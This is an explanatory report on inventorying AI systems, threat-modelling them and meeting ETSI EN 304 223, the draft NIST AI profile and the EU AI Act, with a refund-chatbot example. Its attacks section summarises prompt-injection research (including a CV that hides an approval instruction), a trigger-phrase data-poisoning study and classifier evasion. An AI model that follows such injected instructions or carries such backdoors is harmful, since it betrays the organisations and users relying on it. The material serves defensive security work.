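# Mapping an organisation's AI systems to known threats before claiming security compliance

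## From a list of AI systems to a compliance claim: the steps and the terms

Organisations that use AI often have to assure others that it is secure. A bank may ask a supplier for proof before it signs a contract, and a regulator may demand a formal declaration before a product goes on sale. A compliance claim is a statement to outsiders that a system or an organisation meets a named standard or law. Mapping AI systems to known threats is the security work that can support such a claim. The organisation lists its AI systems, works out how someone could attack each one, looks up weaknesses others have already found in the systems' components, and decides what to fix first.

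An AI system here means a model together with the software, data, accounts and connections through which people use it. The same model can pose different risks in different systems. An attacker who fools it gains little if it only answers questions on a public website, but may gain a lot if it can also read the payroll.

### The six steps

Each step uses what the earlier ones produced.

| Step | What it needs | What it produces |
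|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Purchase records, cloud accounts, network logs, talks with staff | A maintained list of AI systems, with their owners, parts, data and connections |
| Threat model | One entry from the inventory and a catalogue of known attacks | A written account of what the system is worth, who might attack it, by what route, and what stands in the way |
| Known vulnerabilities | The system's parts, with version numbers | The published weaknesses that apply to this system |
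| Ranked mitigations | The threat model and the list of weaknesses | Measures in order of priority |
| Acceptance of residual risk | An estimate of the risk that remains after the mitigations | A decision by a named person to run the system, change it or switch it off |
| Compliance claim | The records from every earlier step, and a stated scope | A statement to customers, auditors or regulators |

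A retailer might have a customer support chatbot that reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and can issue refunds. The inventory entry names the head of customer service as the chatbot's owner, and records which company supplies the model, which database holds the orders and which account pays the refunds. The person writing the threat model starts from that entry and notices that strangers write the messages and that the refunds come from the retailer's own account. There is a trust boundary somewhere between the two, a point where data or commands pass from a less trusted party to a more trusted one. Much of the threat model concerns what protects that boundary.

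To look up known vulnerabilities, an organisation needs to know more about a system than its name and owner. For example, a warning about one version of a software library is useful only if the organisation knows which version it runs. Some organisations therefore keep an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software packages in a system. A mitigation, which standards often call a control, is a measure that makes an attack less likely or less harmful. For the chatbot, a mitigation might be a rule that an employee approves any refund above €50.

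Some risk remains after every mitigation, and somebody has to decide whether to accept it. US federal agencies use an unusually formal process for this, under guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018) includes a formal authorisation to operate. The matching control, which CSF Tools' *CA-6* reproduces, requires an agency to name a senior official who must authorise a system before it starts operating. In the longer wording in Tenable's *CA 6*, these officials "explicitly accept the risk", and they either oversee the system's budget or are responsible for the work it supports. Control of the budget matters because it lets an official choose between paying for another mitigation and accepting the risk, a choice that an engineer without a budget doesn't have.

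The official may also refuse, in which case the system needs more mitigations and a new assessment. NIST's public glossary entry for *risk assessment* allows for this by including controls "planned or in place" among the things an assessor considers.

### Threat, vulnerability and risk

A threat is a way someone or something could harm a system. A vulnerability is a weakness in a particular system that a threat can use. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. US government glossaries make the same distinctions. *Definitions*, from the federal emergency agency FEMA, separates the potential to do harm from the feature that leaves something open to it. NIST's *vulnerability* entry covers weaknesses in an organisation's procedures as well as in software, and most of the twenty-odd definitions in its *risk* entry describe risk as a function of impact and likelihood.

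For the retailer, the threat is a customer who writes a message designed to get a refund for an order that never existed. The vulnerability is that the refund account pays whatever the chatbot requests, without checking for an order. The risk depends on how many people would try this and how much they would take. Adding the missing check removes the vulnerability but not the threat, because dishonest customers could still try. Capping refunds at €5 instead would reduce the risk without fixing the vulnerability.

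The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list is a public catalogue of known software flaws, each with an identifier and a description. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains it with backing from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. The list is awkward to apply to AI systems. The chipmaker NVIDIA argues that a CVE entry for an individual model is usually a mistake, because the flaw is in the framework or application that loads the model. According to CVE Board minutes, a working group holds a similar view and has drafted a playbook on when flaws such as prompt injection should get an identifier. OpenAI's *CVE assignment policy* (2025) provides for identifiers for technical security flaws that outsiders report in the company's products. A search of the list for the name of the chatbot's model may well return nothing, which is little assurance that the chatbot is secure.

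The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the technical severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, published an entry on a flaw in GitLab, a platform where programmers store code and discuss problems. An attacker could use prompt injection to copy the contents of a private discussion. The flaw scores 6.4, or medium. Version 3.1 of the formula adds a term for damage to a term for ease of attack, both calculated from fixed weights. High damage to confidentiality and integrity (the secrecy and the correctness of data), with none to availability, gives 6.42 × (1 − 0.44 × 0.44) = 5.18. An attack over a network, of high complexity, from an account with few privileges, against a victim who must take some action, gives 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.62 × 0.62 = 1.18. The sum is 6.36, which rounds up to 6.4. This score measures severity but doesn't account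 for what a given company discusses in private or who would want to read it, so the company still has to judge its own risk.

### The main attacks

Prompt injection is text that a model is given as data but follows as an instruction. David C's article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it. In SQL injection, a similar attack on ordinary software, a database executes text from a web form as a command. Programmers can prevent this by keeping commands and data apart. A language model only predicts the next piece of text from everything before it, with no such separation, so David C expects prompt injection to remain a residual risk. He writes that a system that cannot tolerate that risk may be a poor use for a language model.

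How often the attack works depends heavily on the test. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Attacks succeeded against every model, in 0.5% of attempts for the most resistant and 8.5% for the least. The researchers call these figures an upper bound because contestants could see the conversation they were attacking, which a real attacker usually cannot. *INFUSE* (2026), a later benchmark, used different attacks and included some older and smaller models. On average, 19.6% of its attack runs ended in compromise. The retailer cannot use either study to predict how often attacks would succeed against its own chatbot.

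Data poisoning means planting material in the data a model learns from. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 planted documents could make a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. That number was enough for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the planted text made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. A hundred documents were too few. The leading models of 2026 are much larger than any tested. Conventional programs do not learn from data, so they have no exact counterpart to this attack.

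Evasion means altering an input so that a model gets it wrong. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on a model that routes Gmail attachments to the right virus scanner. Changing 13 bytes in malicious files made the model err in 90% of cases. Google has since deployed a defence. Ordinary software faces a cruder version of this attack, in which an attacker puts a false header on a file to fool a simple rule-based checker.

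An intruder can steal a model by copying the file that holds it, as with any trade secret. A method specific to AI requires no break-in: the thief asks the model a great many questions and trains a copy on the answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Three US agencies later made similar accusations against six firms, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Companies routinely use the same technique, called distillation, on their own models. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) distinguishes the attack from routine use by intent and legitimacy. If a retailer rents the model behind its chatbot, the loss from this kind of theft falls mainly on the supplier.

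Extraction of training data means prompting a model until it reproduces text it was trained on. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered long passages of copyrighted books from commercial models. A matching passage alone is weak evidence of extraction. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) describes a test in which capable models reproduced text from outside their training data at essentially the same rate as text from inside it, because they were copying it from the prompt. The attack would concern the retailer if it had trained the chatbot on old complaints. An ordinary program can expose a database, but the program itself does not normally contain the records.

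Any software can be compromised through its suppliers. An attacker alters a widely used package, as happened in 2026 with LiteLLM, a program that routes requests to AI providers, and firms then install the altered version themselves. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that AI shares this weakness because it is software, and that it adds new kinds of third-party components, such as datasets and ready-made models.

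Catalogues of attacks on AI tend to omit ordinary break-ins. Kiribuchi and colleagues describe eleven types of attack and assume that general security measures are already in place. A threat model cannot assume that, because a conventional flaw can enable an attack on the model, for example by letting an intruder change what the model reads (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, *Threat Modeling for AI*, 2025).

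### The kinds of compliance claim

The cheapest claim is a self-declaration, in which the organisation states that it meets a standard and no outsider checks the statement. Answers to a customer's security questionnaire are usually self-declarations.

A SOC 2 report gives an independent accounting firm's opinion on a service company's controls, measured against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The criteria always include security, and the company may add others, such as privacy. For a Type I report, the auditor judges whether the controls were suitably designed on a single date. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, commonly three to twelve months. In both cases, the company itself writes the system description that the auditor examines.

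An independent certification body issues an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate to confirm that an organisation runs an information security management system, meaning the policies, roles and reviews it uses to find and treat its risks. ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same approach to managing AI, with security as one of several concerns. Both certificates cover management processes, so a company can hold either one without anyone having tested its chatbot against attacks. The same is true of a clean SOC 2 report.

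In a legal conformity assessment, a maker shows before sale that a product meets the law. The European Union's AI Act requires this for systems it classes as high-risk. Depending on the product, the maker does the assessment itself or brings in an outside body, then signs a declaration that it is legally responsible for. Unlike the ISO certificates, which cover an organisation, the claim covers a particular system.

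### Whether the list has to come first

The list of systems comes first because a compliance claim needs a scope. An audit report, certificate or legal declaration covers a stated product, service or part of a company, and an organisation can't draw that boundary around systems it hasn't listed, or choose controls for them. The auditor can't test how the retailer approves the chatbot's refunds without knowing that the chatbot exists. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues at Intel make a similar argument about a single system. They argue that defenders must know which components attackers want to influence before they can see how a flaw could affect an AI. They acknowledge that this knowledge is often incomplete, because firms can see little of what is inside the models and datasets they buy, and recommend that firms write down and justify their assumptions about those parts.

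Many firms start with a standard's controls instead of a list of their AI systems. A customer demands an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, so staff work through the standard's controls and find the chatbot only when they reach the one that calls for an inventory of information and other assets. Starting with the controls does give a hesitant firm somewhere to begin, and measures such as two-step login and installing software updates promptly are worth having whatever systems staff find later.

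The choice of controls depends on knowing which AI systems the firm has, even if the two steps overlap in time. A firm that finds its chatbot in the fifth month has to go back and check whether the controls it chose in the first month suit a system that takes instructions from strangers. The control list in the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27001 won't help it spot the problem, because the list has no control devoted to prompt injection, a term that dates from the same year. Under the standard, firms assess their risks first and then use the list to check for omissions, so starting with the list reverses the intended order. A firm that does so can also entirely miss shadow AI, the tools that staff use without the organisation's approval or knowledge, because nobody brings them up at meetings.

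A firm that narrows its claim, for example by certifying only its payment service, still needs to list more than that service's parts. If a chatbot outside the certified scope holds a password to the payment database, an attacker has a way in, and only someone who has recorded the chatbot's connections will know. The firm doesn't need a complete inventory before starting other work, but by the time someone signs, it needs to have listed everything inside the scope and everything that can reach into it.

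## What the rules require: ETSI EN 304 223 and the draft NIST profile

How much mapping a firm must do before claiming compliance depends on the text it claims to comply with. ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard adopted in December 2025, requires most of this mapping. The US NIST profile, still in draft, recommends much of the same work, but firms cannot be certified against it. The EU's AI Act will require a narrower version for high-risk systems from December 2027.

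### The European standard

The EU recognises ETSI as one of three European standards bodies. ETSI adopted EN 304 223 on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards. Companies follow it by choice or because a contract with a customer requires it.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) contains 13 principles that cover an AI system from design to disposal. Each principle is divided into short numbered provisions, which use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. A firm can therefore ignore every recommendation and still claim to meet the standard.

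The duties depend on a firm's role. Developers create or adapt AI systems, system operators put them to use, and data custodians control the data. One firm can hold several roles. The retailer with the refund chatbot is probably both a developer and an operator, because it rents a model and connects it to its own orders and refund account.

| Provision | Who | Force | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.2-4 | Developers, operators | Shall | Assess the AI-specific risks of any external component |
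| 5.1.2-6 | Developers, operators | Shall | Give the AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems, and assess their risk |
| 5.1.3-1 | Developers, operators | Shall | Analyse threats and manage security risks |
| 5.1.3-1, second sentence | Developers, operators | Should | Review threat models regularly and cover attacks specific to AI |
| 5.1.3-1.1 | Developers, operators | Shall | Address the risks that arise whenever someone adds or changes a setting |
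| 5.1.3-1.2 | Developers | Shall | Manage the risk from functions the system doesn't need |
| 5.1.3-1.3 | Operators | Shall | Apply controls to the risks found, weighing cost and risk tolerance |
| 5.1.3-2 | Developers, then operators | Shall | Pass on threats that developers cannot resolve |
| 5.1.3-3 | Operators | Should | Get assurance that outside parties can handle the risks they are responsible for |
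| 5.1.3-4 | Developers, operators | Should | Monitor and review the infrastructure continuously |
| 5.2.1-1 | Developers, operators, data custodians | Shall | Maintain a comprehensive inventory of assets, including their interdependencies and connections |
| 5.2.5-1 | Developers | Shall | Test systems for security before release |
| 5.2.5-2 | Operators | Shall | Test before deployment, with the developers' support |

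The inventory provision, 5.2.1-1, requires organisations to record connections as well as names, so the retailer has to record that the chatbot can reach the refund account. But ETSI doesn't define "asset" or specify what an entry must contain. If an employee pastes customers' complaints into a free online tool, the tool isn't obviously one of the retailer's assets, and the retailer never decided to deploy it. A firm could therefore leave out its shadow AI and argue that its inventory is comprehensive.

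The retailer uses the inventory to meet the provisions on external components and permissions. The inventory's list of parts shows which external components to assess. For permissions, the retailer has to compare what the chatbot's account can do with what the chatbot needs to do, which is to read orders and request refunds. If the account can also change a customer's bank details, the retailer has to remove that permission, even if no one has thought of an attack that would use it.

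Provision 5.1.3-1 requires threat analysis but only recommends that it cover attacks specific to AI. Its examples are data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference. In model inversion, an attacker infers sensitive facts about the training data from a model's answers. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a particular record was in that data. All three attacks concern training data, which a retailer that rents its model doesn't control. Prompt injection, the most likely attack on the chatbot, appears in ETSI's introduction but not among these examples.

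Provision 5.1.2-2 partly fills this gap by requiring developers and operators to ensure that their systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks". No chatbot built on a language model could meet this requirement literally, since attackers beat every model in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported. An assessor will have to read "withstand" as resisting some attacks but not all, and ETSI doesn't specify how much resistance is enough.

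Under provision 5.1.3-1.1, the rule on settings, a firm has to review the threats again after every change. The retailer would have to do this if it raised the limit for refunds without an employee's approval from €50 to €500, or let the chatbot read web pages. Under provision 5.4.1-2, developers *should* also treat a major update as a new version and test it again, but this isn't required.

Provision 5.1.3-1.2 requires developers to manage the risks of functions that nobody uses. Many models, for example, accept images as well as text. If the chatbot only needs text, an attacker could still hide instructions in an image. The simplest way to manage that risk is to switch off image input.

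The standard largely leaves the choice of mitigations to the operator. It has no formula for ranking them and allows cost as a reason not to apply one. ETSI also accepts that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" after the controls are in place. The US federal control on authorisation requires a named person to accept that risk, but no provision in the ETSI standard does. The retailer's head of customer service could therefore run the chatbot for years without anyone formally deciding that the remaining risk was tolerable.

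Some of that risk starts with the supplier. A developer that can't resolve a threat has to tell the operators, so that they can include it in their own threat models, and the operators have to tell their users. Prompt injection is an obvious candidate for such a warning. The developer's warning is valuable because the retailer would otherwise have to guess at weaknesses that the model's maker already knows about. Passing it on is awkward for a public chatbot, whose users include the people most likely to attack it. ETSI recommends detailed descriptions but doesn't require them, so the retailer can keep its warning general.

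No provision in the standard requires a firm to check its component versions against a public list of known vulnerabilities. The closest provisions require "secure software supply chain processes", staff awareness of recent vulnerabilities, and security updates from developers where possible. A careful firm would check versions as part of its supply chain process, but a firm that didn't could argue that it had broken no specific rule.

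A firm can't truthfully claim to conform to EN 304 223 without an inventory, a threat analysis, controls and a test before deployment, so it must map its AI systems to threats before making the claim. The quality of that mapping is much less certain, because several details that would make it useful for AI are only recommended.

### Threats as Principle 3, the inventory as Principle 5

ETSI numbers its principles to follow the life of a single system, so threat evaluation, which belongs to the design phase, comes two principles before the asset inventory, which belongs to the development phase. This order doesn't rule out listing systems first, because ETSI doesn't tell firms to finish one principle before they start the next. A firm that claims conformity has to satisfy all of them at once.

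The order makes sense for a system that doesn't exist yet, because there is little to inventory except the plan. The retailer can find the chatbot's trust boundary on a sketch, and adding a check at that stage costs far less than rebuilding the chatbot after launch.

Most organisations, though, already run AI systems when they first open the standard. If they work through it in order, staff may find some systems only after they have analysed the threats, which is also a risk of starting from any other list of controls. The rule on changed settings also depends on somebody knowing which systems have settings and who can change them. These organisations would do better to start with Principle 5 than to follow the numbering.

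### Who checks conformity

A requirement such as "maintain a comprehensive inventory" doesn't specify what evidence an assessor should ask for. ETSI has a companion document on conformance assessment for this purpose, TS 104 216, which it describes as guidance on how to evaluate and validate AI systems against the provisions of EN 304 223.

EN 304 223 lists TS 104 216, the official guidance on how to check conformance, among its informative references, which may help a reader but "are not required for conformance". A firm may therefore claim to meet the standard without having used that guidance. A SOC 2 report requires an outside assessor, but EN 304 223 does not, and it only recommends independent security testers. Because the claim can be a self-declaration, a customer who receives one needs to ask who did the assessment and what method they used.

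### NIST's draft profile

The US approach begins with NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary set of security outcomes. The most detailed outcomes are called subcategories, and version 2.0 has 106 of them. One is that an organisation keeps an inventory of its hardware. A profile adapts the framework to a particular setting.

In December 2025 Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, published a preliminary draft for AI, numbered IR 8596. It has separate columns for securing AI systems, using AI in defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. Each column gives every subcategory a priority. A 1 means high priority, for work that organisations should typically do soonest. A 2 means moderate priority, for the work that comes next. A 3 means "foundational", for work that matters but may be less urgent, and the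 draft warns that this is not the same as low priority. These are the ratings for securing AI in the rows closest to the mapping:

| Row | Outcome | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| ID.AM-01 | Inventory of hardware | 3 |
| ID.AM-02 | Inventory of software, services and systems | 2 |
| ID.AM-03 | Record of authorised network traffic and data flows | 1 |
| ID.AM-04 | Inventory of services from suppliers | 2 |
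| ID.AM-05 | Ranking of assets by importance | 2 |
| ID.AM-07 | Inventory of data, with its origin and other details | 1 |
| ID.AM-08 | Management of systems and data throughout their life | 1 |
| ID.RA-01 | Finding and recording vulnerabilities | 1 |
| ID.RA-02 | Receiving intelligence about threats | 2 |
| ID.RA-03 | Identifying threats to the organisation | 1 |
| ID.RA-04 | Recording the likelihood and impact of attacks | 1 |
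| ID.RA-05 | Using all of this to understand risk and rank responses | 3 |

The framework currently has no row ID.AM-06.

These ratings would make a strange work plan. Finding vulnerabilities in assets is rated 1, but listing the software and systems that might contain them is rated 2. Recording likelihood and impact is rated 1, but using those records to decide what to fix first is rated 3. A security team that worked through the ratings in order could collect a long list of flaws and put off deciding which ones mattered.

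The ratings probably measure, in part, how much AI changes a task. For ID.RA-05, the column on securing AI contains only "standard cybersecurity practices apply", meaning that an existing security programme should be enough. But the draft isn't consistent. Incident response plans also get a 3, although their entry describes steps specific to AI, such as restoring an earlier version of a model. The inventory of suppliers' services gets a 2, although according to its entry AI doesn't change the method. Megas and colleagues call the exercise subjective and tell organisations to adjust the numbers to their own circumstances.

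Many security teams sort their fixes by CVSS score, which is probably not enough for ranking AI risks either. The chatbot's weakness to prompt injection will often have no published score, so a list sorted this way could omit it.

The comments under the ratings are more useful than the ratings. In the row on software inventories, the draft notes that a firm may struggle to spot AI inside products it has bought. On data flows, it suggests sorting network traffic by whether it comes from staff, ordinary automated processes, the firm's AI tools or outside, which could reveal an AI tool missing from the inventory. The clearest description of an AI inventory is in the column on using AI for defence, where the draft lists models, programming interfaces, keys, agents, data, integrations and permissions. The retailer would want all of these in the chatbot's entry too, but a reader interested only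 in securing AI could easily miss the list.

In the draft NIST profile's row on managing changes, ID.RA-07, Megas and colleagues warn that it can be difficult or impossible to predict how a change will affect a model without making the change and testing the result. If they are right, ETSI's requirement to reconsider threats after a new setting gives limited protection unless the firm also follows the recommendation to test.

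NIST had planned to release an initial public draft during 2026, but no later draft had appeared by mid-November. NIST received more than 1,400 comments, and its *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for a working session in April, reports that readers found the priority scheme unclear. The essay considers better definitions, a fourth level, and a scale showing how far AI changes each task. NIST prefers to drop the priorities altogether, partly because sectors differ, AI changes quickly, and a security team might lose a budget argument if the profile gave its most urgent task the lowest rating. NIST also proposes replacing "standard cybersecurity practices apply" with a plainer statement that it found no AI-specific considerations.

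In August, *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) recorded further requests, including consistent terminology and example use cases. In November, the project's web page, now titled NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence". A firm that planned around the ratings of 1 to 3 should expect them to disappear.

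The profile does not specify whether mapping must come before a compliance claim. It recommends nearly every step, but it is voluntary, describes outcomes rather than requirements, and has no procedure for certifying firms. A supplier that says it "follows the Cyber AI Profile" gives customers very little information unless it also states which draft it used, which outcomes it has achieved and for which systems.

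### The control overlays

NIST is working on more specific guidance, a set of AI overlays for SP 800-53. SP 800-53 is a large catalogue of security controls, including the one that requires a senior official to authorise a system. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to one kind of system. The AI overlays cover five cases: generative AI such as chatbots, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers.

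NIST aimed to issue the first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. A year later, the project's renamed web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still listed only a concept paper from August 2025 and an outline from January 2026. That outline, NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline Jan2026* (2026), sketches a general method and an overlay for predictive AI, which includes systems that forecast demand or flag suspicious payments. The retailer's chatbot belongs under generative AI or single agents, and the page has no outline for either.

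The overlays may not bind private firms even once they are finished. NIST says organisations can use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like. The overlays could still matter in contracts, because a customer can require a named control more easily than a broad outcome. Like the profile, they so far leave the question of mapping open.

### Articles 9 and 15 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act is law, unlike the standard and the profile. Article 9 requires a risk management system for every high-risk AI system, and Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider is responsible for both. This is broadly the company that develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name.

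Article 9 requires the provider to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks, evaluate them under normal use and foreseeable misuse, adopt measures against them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This process continues for as long as the system is in use. The provider also has to test the system before sale, against metrics and thresholds it has set in advance. This goes further than ETSI's testing provisions, which have no pass threshold, although under Article 9 the provider still chooses its own.

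Article 9 covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so a fraudulent refund, which harms the retailer's finances, would normally fall outside it. Article 15 is closer to a security threat model. It requires a high-risk system to resist outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to make a model err, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. The article doesn't mention prompt injection, but an injected instruction is plainly an attempt to alter a system's output.

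These duties don't apply yet. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that Regulation 2026/1744 postponed the main deadline by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. That deadline covers the eight areas in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, education and access to essential services. High-risk AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, has until August 2028. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, also shows the law taking full effect in 2028. According to Mills, the delay didn't change the content of the risk management duties.

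The retailer's chatbot falls outside all eight areas, so Articles 9 and 15 won't cover it even after the new deadline. However, the duty to tell customers that they are dealing with an AI has applied since August 2026. Articles 9 and 15 will cover software that ranks job applicants, because recruitment is one of the eight areas. If the retailer buys such software, the supplier must do the work required by both articles, and the retailer has other duties as the user.

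The Act makes threat analysis a condition of claiming compliance for a high-risk system, because the provider has to document its risk management and security measures before it signs its legal declaration. Neither article requires an inventory of every AI system the company runs. They imply a list, since a company has to know which of its products are high-risk, but a provider with one such product could satisfy both articles without recording its customer service chatbot.

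A provider can use ETSI EN 304 223 to organise its compliance work, but still has to show separately that it meets Article 15 of the Act. The Act gives a legal presumption of compliance to providers that follow harmonised standards, which European bodies write at the Commission's request and the EU lists in its Official Journal. ETSI published EN 304 223 as an ordinary European Standard, so following it doesn't give a provider that presumption.

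### Whether the rules only produce paperwork

A sceptical engineer could object that a firm can meet many of these requirements by writing documents. Under EN 304 223, an operator may use a poorly documented model if it records its reasons, assesses the risk and adds some mitigating controls. It must test before deployment, but no provision states what result is good enough. The retailer could find in testing that its chatbot pays out on a fake order. It could then file the test report, argue that a better control would cost too much, and launch, even though its staff could have added the missing order check in the time they spent on the file.

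Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, makes the related complaint that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. She also argues that the 2026 amendments mainly bought the EU more time. The engineer's objection is more damaging than this complaint about the size of the burden, because a heavy burden might be worth bearing if it made systems safer, and the rule-makers offer little evidence that it does. ETSI's standard contains no data on whether firms that follow it suffer fewer attacks, and Megas and colleagues base their priorities on expert opinion and observations in the field.

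One reply is that some provisions are hard to meet with paperwork alone. If the chatbot's account can read the payroll, an assessor can log in and see that it can, whatever is written in the policy. An assessor can also check the firm's cloud bills for systems missing from the inventory. The written record has practical uses too. When a supplier announces a flaw, a firm with a current inventory can search it for the affected systems instead of asking around. And a manager who has to sign a statement that the chatbot failed its test may decide to fix it first.

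The reply works best for provisions about the state of a system, such as its permissions and connections, because an outsider can check them directly. It works less well for activities such as threat analysis and testing, because a firm can do them badly and still have a document to show for it. For those, a customer who wants more than paperwork should ask for the threat model, the test results (including the attacks that succeeded) and a list of what the firm changed afterwards.

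## Building the inventory: the AI use case lists of US federal agencies

US federal agencies must publish lists of how they use AI, and outside auditors have checked several of those lists. Few private companies publish anything comparable. The federal lists are therefore the best public evidence of how well large organisations carry out the inventory step.

### What agencies have to list

A December 2020 executive order required US federal agencies to list their AI uses, and Congress wrote the requirement into law two years later. The current rules are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the director of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), numbered M-25-21. Agencies must list their AI uses at least once a year, send the list to OMB and post a public version. The memorandum covers executive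 departments and independent regulators, but the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department don't have to submit a list. The Defense Department does keep its own count. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, puts it at 378 uses in February.

OMB takes its definition of AI from the defence authorisation act for 2019. Software counts if it learns from data, or if it does a task that would otherwise need human-like perception, planning or communication. Programs that only apply rules written by people don't count. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit of the list kept by the tax agency, the IRS, notes that agencies had to include every regression model (a formula fitted to past data) in 2023 but not in 2024. An agency's total could therefore fall in 2024 even if it was still using all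 the same systems.

Each entry on the list is a use case, which OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines as a specific scenario in which an agency develops, buys or uses AI for its work. A model can therefore appear in several entries, and an entry can cover several models. Agencies must include pilots, projects still in development and recently retired uses, even if a contractor supplied the AI. They may leave out AI in national security systems and most basic and applied research.

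OMB also lists 20 everyday uses of commercial products that an agency can report once for the whole organisation, unless a particular use is high-impact. The list includes sorting incoming email, writing code, searching the agency's own information and running security controls, all of which would interest an attacker.

For other uses, OMB's form has up to 23 fields. The agency names the use and any vendor, explains what problem the AI addresses and what it produces, and gives its stage of development. It also states whether the use involves personal information, describes the data behind the model, and names the authorised IT system the AI belongs to, if there is one. Deployed high-impact uses have nine more fields, on topics such as testing, monitoring and appeals. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on rights or safety.

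### The latest totals

The latest combined list covers 2025. OMB published it on 14 April 2026 with 3,611 uses, of which agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The Department of Health and Human Services reported the most uses (447), followed by NASA (425) and Veterans Affairs (367). Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) also gives 445 high-impact uses, nearly half of them at Veterans Affairs, and 102 uses that run on a version of Microsoft's Copilot.

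The agency count and the growth rate both vary by source. Government Executive counts 56 agencies, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 41. The other 15 probably filed a return with no individual uses to report. Growth since 2024 is 105% if measured from the 1,757 uses in OMB's announcement, or 69% if measured from the 2,133 that, according to FedScoop, the 2024 list ultimately contained.

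Some of the growth was only in reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had started to include research projects and hadn't changed its actual use much (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). Without NASA, the increase falls from 69% to about 51%. A security team that counts its own systems every year will have the same difficulty, because a rising total may mean more AI or a better search.

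### What the auditors found

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) compared the early lists of 23 large civilian agencies with the federal instructions. Three agencies reported no AI. Of the other 20, 15 had incomplete or inaccurate entries. Some left out required facts, such as the stage of development, and two listed software that they later decided wasn't AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reported that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) didn't check whether its entries were AI, and that one of its two cybersecurity entries wasn't.

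OMB has since clarified its instructions and begun to publish the agencies' lists together in one format. In February 2026, GAO found that the DHS list contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). This is progress, but a complete entry can still reveal little. For a face-matching app used by immigration officers, DHS answers the monitoring question with "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established" and gives no results. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses across the government still lacked some of the required risk information.

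The most detailed recent audit is GAO's report on the IRS. The auditors checked the agency's internal June 2025 list for blank fields, duplicates and contradictory dates. They also looked for missing systems by reading other documents and interviewing the officials responsible. The list had 126 active uses, and 62 entries had at least one problem. Over a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit, and nearly a tenth had no status or stage. One entry combined two separate tools, one that translates computer code and a chatbot that answers questions about code. IRS officials defended this by saying that programmers use both tools in the same work. For security, the auditors were surely right to object, because tools that run independently can have different weaknesses.

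Whole systems were missing too. The IRS had left out the face-matching technology that a contractor, ID.me, uses to verify taxpayers' identities, as well as several tools that criminal investigators use to gather information online. Other systems were added late. Work on a tool to spot possible insider threats began in November 2022, but it wasn't added to the list until June 2025.

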